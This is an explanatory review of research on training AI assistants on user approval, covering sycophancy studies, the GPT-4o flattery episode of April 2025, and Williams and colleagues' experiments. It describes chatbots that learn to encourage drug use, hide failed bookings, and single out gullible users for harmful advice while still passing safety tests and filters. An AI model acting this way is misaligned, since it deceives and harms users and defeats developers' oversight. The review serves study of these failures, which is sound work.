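Neither side of the argument supports treating a request for "whatever works" as consent to every method. Consent should be specific, so the assistant would respond by listing the methods and personal details it proposes to use, with a few sample messages. The user might accept evening reminders and harsh language but rule out any mention of their father. When users have no firm view, Lang suggests cautiously defaulting to factual claims in plain text, worded to bias the user as little as possible. Specific consent also rules out the invented statistic, because a user who had approved that particular lie wouldn't believe it.

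The user must be able to withdraw consent at any time, and when they do, the system may ask at most the one question they agreed to. Consent should also expire after perhaps a month unless the user actively renews it, and sooner after an important change, such as a bereavement or a new diagnosis.

The developer shouldn't reward the assistant for obtaining consent. Suppose 30% of smokers agree to harsh messages when the assistant asks on an ordinary morning, and 70% agree when it asks just after they have mentioned a coughing fit. An assistant rewarded for each agreement will learn to ask after coughing fits. It could also learn to draw out messages such as "I'm glad you pushed me" if those were rewarded. It would be safer to ask for consent on a fixed screen that the assistant doesn't control, and to keep the answers out of its training data.

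### What evidence would settle

Much of this dispute is factual and could be studied. Researchers could recruit smokers who ask for "whatever works" and randomly assign them to give blanket consent, to approve individual methods after seeing sample messages, or to receive only open, untailored support. Breath tests over the following year would show who was still smoking, and an independent interviewer could ask participants what they thought of the methods. If people agreed just as often after seeing the samples, and approved of the methods just as often a year later, the worry about uninformed consent would be much weaker. If many withdrew after seeing the samples, they hadn't understood what they were agreeing to.

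Researchers could also ask people who told the assistant to stop at night whether they still wanted it to stop a few days later. If nine in ten took it back, there would be a stronger case for letting users bind themselves in advance. If half stood by it, an assistant that kept pressing would often be overriding a real change of mind. Researchers could also estimate how much of the consent the assistant produces by comparing how many people agree when it asks with how many agree when shown a fixed consent screen.

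Akbulut and colleagues think manipulation harms a person even when it leaves them no worse off. Someone who shares this view would object to manipulative messages even if every smoker quit, so these results would not change their mind.

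## Whether approval and outcomes diverge in real use

The figures in the angry-message example were invented so that users prefer the reply they are more likely to regret. Since late 2025, several research groups have measured what real people approve of along with something other than their ratings. Approval could mislead a developer in two ways. People might prefer a system that leaves them worse off, so that optimising for approval harms them. Or they might prefer one of two systems that leave them equally well off, so that optimising for approval does them no good.

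### Approval of conversations that could do harm

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's.

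Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still produce 76,000 such cases. Personal topics were riskier. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up some 40% of all use.

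The false beliefs usually started with the user, who suggested something, often about what another person was thinking. Claude then confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation.

The researchers then checked whether users liked such conversations, using a second set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three risks, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

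The researchers then looked at conversations in which the harm appeared to have already happened. Users who had adopted a false belief also gave more thumbs-up than average. In the main sample, such users had ended relationships or lost money because of the belief, and most still held it. Users who had acted against their values, for example by sending a message that Claude drafted and then regretting it, gave far fewer thumbs-up than average.

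The most likely explanation is that users' ratings reflect only the harm they have noticed. By the time people regret sending a message, they have usually seen how the other person reacted, while a user who wrongly believes that their colleagues are spying on them still thinks the help was good. Asking for ratings later, as Liang and colleagues did in their shop experiment, would catch more of the regretted messages but might miss the false beliefs entirely.

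Part of this contrast comes from the method. The researchers identified regretted actions largely by looking for expressions of regret, so low ratings in that group are to be expected. A user who clicked thumbs-up, sent the message and never came back would count as satisfied. Ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The high ratings might therefore reflect the kind of person who has these conversations. They don't seem to reflect the topic, since the pattern was similar across topics.

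### The effect of being told one is right

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning replies to participants. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models take the user's side, then tested the effect on 2,405 people.

The paper reports that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which could mean a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, human advisers affirmed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the reported gap is 48%. The models' rate would be 58% if that gap is a relative increase, or 87% if it is in percentage points.

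The 49% figure appears to be in percentage points, since the paper's charts label each model with its difference from the 39% baseline. The paper also reports a gap of 51% on a set of posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where the human baseline is 0% and a ratio is impossible. The average of 48, 51 and 47 (the percentage of harmful actions that models endorsed in a third test) also rounds to 49. On general advice, the models therefore affirmed people more than twice as often as human advisers did, and "49% more often" understates the gap.

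Other features of the method make the gap look larger. The baseline is 0% because the researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On the general questions, they counted only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of the action (885 of 3,027 for a typical model), so a model that usually stayed neutral could still have a high score. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

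In two of the three experiments, participants imagined being the author of one of four posts that the forum had condemned. They read a reply that either affirmed the author's behaviour or sided with the forum. One experiment also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The table gives the effect of affirmation on scales that run up to 7:

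| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated the reply as high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trusted the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trusted the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
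| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Neither a colder tone nor an AI label weakened the effect on people's judgement, although participants trusted the supposed AI less. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote to the other person, and 50% of those who had read the affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read the critical one.

The results from the imagined conflicts are good evidence that people can prefer a reply that misleads them, at least if the forum's verdict was fair. The live chats are closer to real use but harder to interpret, because nobody had established who was at fault. A participant whose flatmate had behaved badly may have been right not to apologise. All the measures also came straight after the conversation, so they show only what people intended to do about the conflict.

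The live chats compared two versions of the model. According to the instructions quoted in an earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of flattery with the effect of condemnation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

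Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral version, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, 1,099 people considered conflicts with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. After a single conversation, people who used the sycophantic version didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. Both this result and Cheng and colleagues' can be right, because blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise. But the comparison suggests that some of the gap Cheng and colleagues measured came from the critical model making people more contrite.

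### Liking a system over several weeks

People's opinions of a system may change as they use it for longer. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each participant talked to one of five versions of the model, which differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait. Adding the vector made the model chattier, warmer and more likely to claim feelings, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant.

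On scales from 0 to 100, the relationship-seeking versions differed from the distant ones as follows, averaged over the study where people answered repeatedly:

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intended to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time and the distant ones more so. A developer who relied on first impressions would have overestimated the lasting advantage of a relationship-seeking model by almost a factor of three.

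Meanwhile, participants' sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", a pattern known from addiction research. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did.

Appeal and attachment both peaked about halfway between the unmodified model and the warmest version. The researchers estimated that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level of warmth.

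Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and their wanting had gone up or down. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency forming. About a quarter would show this pattern if both had moved up or down at random, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, about one more showed the pattern. When people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version were compared with people who had neither those topics nor that version, the difference was one more for every 11.

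### Whether people were better off

The relationship-seeking versions were more engaging and produced more attachment, but after four weeks they had made no detectable difference to participants' emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). People felt slightly better straight after talking to these warm models, but this effect faded over the month.

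The topic of conversation mattered more. Kirk and colleagues assigned some participants to discuss personal and emotional matters and the others to discuss British politics. At first, the emotional group found the chatbot 3.9 points more likeable than the political group did. After a month, the emotional group's emotional health was slightly worse than the political group's, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was somewhat better off. That comparison is weak because people weren't randomly assigned to the separate group, but it suggests that the emotional conversations neither helped nor directly harmed participants.

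A defender of approval could argue that developers might only need to ask users "did this help?" instead of "did you like this?" Participants' ratings of helpfulness fit the health results better than their ratings of how likeable the chatbot was. They rated the warm models no more helpful than the distant ones, and over the month they rated the emotional conversations less helpful than the political ones.

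The main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues counts against that solution. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic group found their chatbot more helpful than the other groups found theirs, and felt more understood by it. But at the end they were less satisfied with their contact with other people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

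The sycophantic group spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13, and this smaller difference statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. That is plausible, but the analysis can't prove the cause because the researchers didn't vary the feeling of being understood on its own.

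In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic style was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected if people had no preference. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other styles to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up doesn't record which of these reasons a user had for giving it.

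Users can also show approval by acting on advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), mostly based at the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the control group. People followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice.

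Yet discussing a problem did not improve participants' well-being more than chatting about hobbies. Those who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who chatted about hobbies, which isn't surprising after 20 minutes on a personal problem, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Participants who got advice from a model that had information about them followed it slightly more often than those whose model had none (77.7% compared with 73.6%). They also felt slightly better at follow-up, but no better than people who had chatted about hobbies.

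People who followed the personal advice said it had made them feel better, rating this benefit about one point higher out of five than those who didn't follow it. Their measured well-being also improved more, so approval and outcomes were correlated across individuals. But the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. Perhaps acting on any suggestion lifts people's mood, or people who are ready to change their lives both follow advice and improve. In either case, a developer who saw only the satisfied followers would have credited the personal advice with a benefit that advice about hobbies provided equally well.

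### How far the evidence goes

None of these trials found a large harm. Ibrahim and colleagues measured a drop in satisfaction of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The researchers had labelled the measure exploratory before the trial, and they chose conversation topics in which uncritical agreement was likely to do harm. The sycophantic version did no worse than the neutral one on two of their main measures, intellectual humility and feeling understood by other people.

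The Claude ratings have a different weakness, because users choose whether to leave one. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 users are satisfied, both in ordinary conversations and in those with disempowerment potential. In ordinary conversations, 1% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating, which gives 7 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down, or 54% positive. If satisfied users are twice as likely to leave a rating in conversations with disempowerment potential, which are more emotional, those conversations get 14 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down, or 70% positive. Users would seem to prefer them despite being equally satisfied with both kinds.

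Some of the attachment may also be ordinary familiarity. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose among users of every version of the model, including the distant ones. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Their perceptions of its competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it was personalised.

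An assistant can fail to improve someone's mental health without harming them, and nobody expects a recipe or a film recommendation to improve it. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 6–8% of participants crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety or became reliably worse, but the rate was very similar whether they had discussed problems or hobbies. However, the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, so the result provides little evidence about unfiltered chatbots or people in a crisis.

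Other studies have found benefits. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared chatting with a chatbot to writing a journal, and found that people felt better after five-minute conversations. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app. Students who had the app reported slightly less loneliness and a slightly stronger sense of belonging over time than those who didn't. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked AI advice above the most popular Reddit replies overall and on effectiveness and warmth.

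These findings make it hard to argue that talking to an AI about one's life is generally bad for people, but they provide weaker support for optimising for approval. The improvement in mood was immediate, and Kirk and colleagues found that such improvements can fade without benefiting anyone's health. Flourish is an app built to improve well-being, so its success is weak evidence about an assistant tuned for thumbs-up ratings. The experts judged the quality of the advice without seeing what happened to the people who took it.

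In several trials of personal conversations, people liked a system more, or readily acted on its advice, without ending up better off. The evidence that the better-liked system leaves people worse off is much weaker. It consists mainly of judgements about conflicts, made minutes after a conversation, and a small drop in social satisfaction after three weeks. These studies give little reason to distrust users' approval in programming and other tasks where they can check the result themselves.

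### A study that would settle it

A decisive study would compare two versions of an assistant that people already use, one tuned for approval and one that more often asks questions and raises the other person's side of a conflict. Both would have to be safe enough to release, so that nobody receives advice the researchers expect to do harm. The researchers would randomly assign volunteers who regularly ask for personal advice to one version for six months. A third group would agree not to use AI for personal matters, which would help show whether a version harms people or only fails to help them.

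Every participant would rate a random selection of replies, so that the ratings wouldn't come only from people who chose to leave them, and would rate the same replies again a month later. At the start, participants would write down what they wanted from their important relationships. At the end, an interviewer who didn't know which version of the assistant they had used would ask what had happened. With everyone's consent, a friend or partner would also answer a few questions, in case the assistant had changed how the participant saw the relationship. Researchers would also need to check some of the factual beliefs participants took from their conversations, because users who hold false beliefs don't report them as a problem.

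The study would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the one Ibrahim and colleagues found, and about 6,300 to detect one a quarter the size. Detecting rare harms would take even more data. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actions that users regretted in 0.018% of conversations. At that rate, if 6,300 people had five conversations a week for six months, there would be about 150 cases in each group that used the assistant, enough to detect a large difference between the versions but not a small one.

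If the version with the higher initial ratings also led to better relationships and fewer regrets, or did equally well within a margin set in advance, developers could reasonably keep using approval as a guide for personal advice. If it did worse and users rated it lower a month later, developers could still rely on users' judgement but ask for it later. If it did worse and users still preferred it a month later, no rating would be enough, and developers would have to measure outcomes directly.

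## Whether training on approval produces flattery and manipulation

People sometimes give high ratings to replies that mislead them, but training on ratings doesn't necessarily make a model flatter or manipulate its users. Raters' preference for agreement may be too weak to matter, and developers combine approval with other signals that may outweigh it.

Researchers have suspected a link since at least 2023, when Sharma, Tong and others published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, the paper found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities. This bias in the ratings doesn't establish how much flattery models learn from them, since models may also pick it up from the human writing they are first trained on.

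### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot repeatedly on its users' ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from their point of view on a scale of 1 to 10.

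In each round, the researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the cycle continued until ratings stopped rising. The researchers did this in four settings:

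| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage drug use, violence and theft |
| Bookings | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, ignore the error, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The good time they had after taking a risk | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
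| Politics | Agreement with their views | To endorse even extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a chef who had given up heroin after an overdose asked about taking a small dose before a food critic's visit. The trained chatbot called it "a great idea". In the advice setting, it told a transplant patient that skipping one dose of anti-rejection medicine probably wouldn't make much difference. Before training, the model rarely behaved badly, except in the advice setting, where it sometimes did. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers got similar results with three Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model.

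The booking setting doesn't depend on any weakness in the user. Almost anyone would be pleased to hear that their table is reserved, because they can't see the error message and won't find out that the booking failed until they arrive at the restaurant. The other settings depend on users who reward bad advice, which most real users probably don't do.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues divided users of a therapy chatbot into two groups. "Gameable" users rated harmful encouragement highly, and the others preferred sound advice. Before each conversation, the chatbot received notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else appropriately.

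In the study's example, two versions of a man called Mateo, one independent and one gullible, tell a chatbot that they have been shouting at their staff and their wife and want to stop. The chatbot praises the independent Mateo for admitting the problem and offers to explore its causes. It tells the gullible Mateo that his wife needs to be "more submissive".

Suppose 2% of users are gameable and rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while the others rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. Sound advice for everyone gives an average rating of 7.94, and encouragement for everyone gives 2.14. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving the others sound advice raises the average to 8.02, so a system optimising for ratings will learn to do this if it can tell the groups apart. The developer would see a rise of only 0.08 points over giving everyone sound advice.

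The notes made it easy to tell the groups apart, so Williams and colleagues also tried subtler cues, with half of the users gameable. When the only difference was that gameable users' notes mentioned liking red, the chatbot learned to target those users. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to rely on how users responded during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. In the version published the following year, Williams and colleagues are somewhat more cautious and say that targeting depends partly on how easily a model can identify susceptible users.

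### Why tests and safeguards missed it

The researchers gave the therapy chatbots standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. One measures how far a user's suggested answer sways the model on quiz questions, and another how far it changes its feedback on a piece of work when the user says, for example, that they like it. Lower scores are better:

| Therapy chatbot | Swayed on quiz answers | Swayed on feedback | Toxic language |
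|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Safety data added to training | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better on the tests than the original model. Nothing in the tests suggests that the user is gullible, so they never trigger the harmful behaviour. To detect this behaviour, a developer would have to test the chatbot on conversations like those it was trained on, including the notes about users.

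As a safeguard (last row), Williams and colleagues mixed examples from two public safety datasets into the training data. In some runs, these examples made up three-quarters of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved the test scores, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was solved.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that followed written principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably, for two reasons.

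In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. It apparently learned from borderline cases that more encouragement earned higher ratings, then encouraged users more strongly than those examples did. The filter might work better if it checked replies before users saw them, because the conversations it let through were much less harmful than average.

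In the booking and advice settings, the filter often failed to recognise the problem. It stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking at all. When a user who wanted a film festival pass worried about subtitles, the chatbot agreed that they could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning that the booking system had failed. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see such errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but it still missed many of these cases.

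Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, but occasionally it openly described exploiting the user's weaknesses. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, though the behaviour is manipulative with or without intent.

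### What simulated users can establish

Williams and colleagues show that if some users reward harmful replies, and the chatbot can recognise those users, ordinary training can teach it to target them. They don't show how many real users are like that. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable. They also acknowledge that some settings are unrealistic, since the booking tool always fails and the harmful actions in the advice setting always turn out pleasantly.

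Real feedback is also much sparser. Han and colleagues found heart reactions on only about 0.1% of messages. If gameable users make up 2% of the population and react as often as everyone else, about one message in 50,000 would carry a reaction from one of them. A chatbot that writes 100 million messages a day would still get 2,000 of these reactions, but most would be to harmless replies. Williams and colleagues didn't test whether a model can learn from a signal this weak.

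Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about whether factual answers and computer code were correct. The model that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions from real users learned to say "bye" more often, which is also a way of gaming feedback, though fairly harmless. Neither result is as serious as encouraging drug use.

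Paid annotators are harder to target than users because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply. It can learn to exploit weaknesses that most annotators share, but it can't adapt its approach to each annotator. A chatbot that learns from its own users and remembers their earlier conversations can adapt its approach to each user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

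The best-known case in a commercial product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing four days later. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to how the model used memory, and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

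An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores the questioning reply to the angry message 1.1 and the validating reply 1.0. The developer then adds each reply's share of thumbs-up (0.6 and 0.8, respectively), multiplied by a weight. At a weight of 0.4, the questioning reply wins by 1.34 to 1.32. At 0.6, the validating reply wins by 1.48 to 1.46. The higher weight would make the trained model tend to validate, even though users' preferences have not changed and the main signal still favours the questioning reply.

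Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of those results, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, choices between replies and patterns of use, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to earn approval by flattery.

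By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if users in a trial liked it. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which is still an approval signal.

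The episode fits the theory that training on approval produces flattery but doesn't prove it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, each of which had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI also said in its first statement that it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, so the use of these ratings alone can't explain why this update was so much worse than earlier ones.

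### How much raters prefer agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used three public datasets of people's choices between replies to test whether people generally prefer flattery. A language model graded how far each reply agreed with the user, from strongly challenging a claim to explicitly endorsing it. The model also judged whether the claim was valid, because agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophantic. Its judgements of whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

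The table shows how often the reply that people preferred was more or less agreeable than the alternative:

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

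On average, people preferred agreement only modestly, and often when the user was right. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple theory that models flatter because annotators generally like agreement.

Their more detailed results are less reassuring about Chatbot Arena. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal conflict, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, larger than for valid facts. In HH-RLHF it was only 3.4 points, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. The Chatbot Arena figure may be imprecise, since the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and near that minimum the margin of error would be well over ten points. But it concerns the kind of conversation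 in which flattery is most worrying, and of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the closest to ordinary users rating a chatbot.

To explain such differences, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate replies to their own questions reward sycophancy more than independent raters do, because they are more likely to share the mistaken belief in the question. They haven't tested this, and the three datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings from users are a riskier training signal than the judgements of paid independent raters.

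### How training can enlarge a small preference

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined people's choices but didn't train a model on them. A small preference in such choices can have a large effect on a trained model if the developer optimises hard enough. Excluding ties, people in Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time. Suppose a preference model treats this as a simple preference for agreement, and the starting model agrees half the time. In the idealised formula for RLHF, where β is how hard the developer optimises, the trained model then agrees 59% of the time with β = 1 and 75% with β = 3. With the weaker preference in Community Alignment, it agrees only 57% of the time even with β = 3.

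Shapira and colleagues prove that the effect also depends on how evenly the starting model is split between agreeing with the user and correcting them. If agreeing replies score one point higher than correcting ones and β = 1, a model that agrees half the time ends up agreeing 73% of the time, while one that agrees 1% of the time, because it assigns a high probability to the user being wrong, reaches 2.7%. This suggests that training on approval should do less damage on well-known facts than on personal conflicts, where the model has only one side's account and several responses are plausible.

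The average preference can even point in the wrong direction. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing replies with a correction. They prefer nine of the agreeing replies 60% of the time, but the tenth is so offensive that they choose it only 1% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reply's score advantage is the logarithm of its odds of winning:

$$0.9 \times \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} + 0.1 \times \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -0.09$$

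Agreeing replies therefore score slightly lower on average than the correction, and very light training makes agreement slightly rarer. But training with β = 1 almost eliminates the offensive reply and makes the other nine more likely, so a model that started out agreeing half the time ends up agreeing 57% of the time. A developer who looked only at average scores would have expected agreement to fall.

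Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available preference models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

The researchers then used these preference models for best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of N replies. Selecting from more replies made sycophancy more common on questions where agreeing replies had scored higher than correcting ones, and rarer on the other questions. The model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it. This is the most direct evidence that a preference model can cause sycophancy, although it concerns factual questions, and the researchers had instructed the model to produce the agreeing and correcting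 replies they scored.

### Flattery without human raters

Many developers now use a language model as the judge during training. This removes human approval from that step, but it may not remove the preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

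For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one version of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the versions trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained to emphasise the opposites. The gap had grown from 0.34 percentage points after ten steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further.

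All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and the largest gap was almost six points, for supportiveness. But the effect is small, particularly compared with the 37.89% rate of inappropriate agreement in a model trained under a neutral judge. The researchers had also deliberately chosen values likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, some emphasised rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

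This experiment shows that sycophancy can come from how a developer describes good behaviour, even without user ratings. A company that stopped using ratings after an episode like the GPT-4o update could bring the problem back by telling an AI judge to reward supportive replies. Personalisation can also increase inappropriate agreement without further training, and in the same study it had a larger effect than the rubrics.

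### A preference model that made no difference

Sharma and colleagues found no such increase when they tested one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, for example by asking the model to confirm a dubious belief or make a personal decision for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a stronger model judged which were disempowering. They then selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger samples.

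Stronger selection did not change the share of disempowering replies much. Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential higher than average, so one might have expected a worse result. This suggests that a preference model trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness can avoid making the problem worse.

But the preference model didn't reduce the problem either, even though less disempowering replies were often available. Sharma and colleagues also report only the overall rate, which may hide effects in both directions. The rate would stay flat if the preference model favoured disempowering replies in half the conversations and disfavoured them equally in the rest. Shapira and colleagues found such a split when they separated their questions by which replies scored higher.

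The judge also sometimes classified near-identical replies differently, which would make a real effect harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already been fully trained as an assistant, and if that training used similar preference models, selecting among its replies would show only the effect of further optimisation.

### Why the findings are compatible

These studies measured different things. Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot solely for the approval of users who sometimes rewarded harmful replies, and continued until ratings stopped rising. Anthropic's preference model also accounted for honesty and harm. Before April 2025, OpenAI's main reward signal seems to have restrained flattery in a similar way. Training on approval can therefore push a model towards flattery even if the finished product shows little of it, because other parts of the training counteract the effect.

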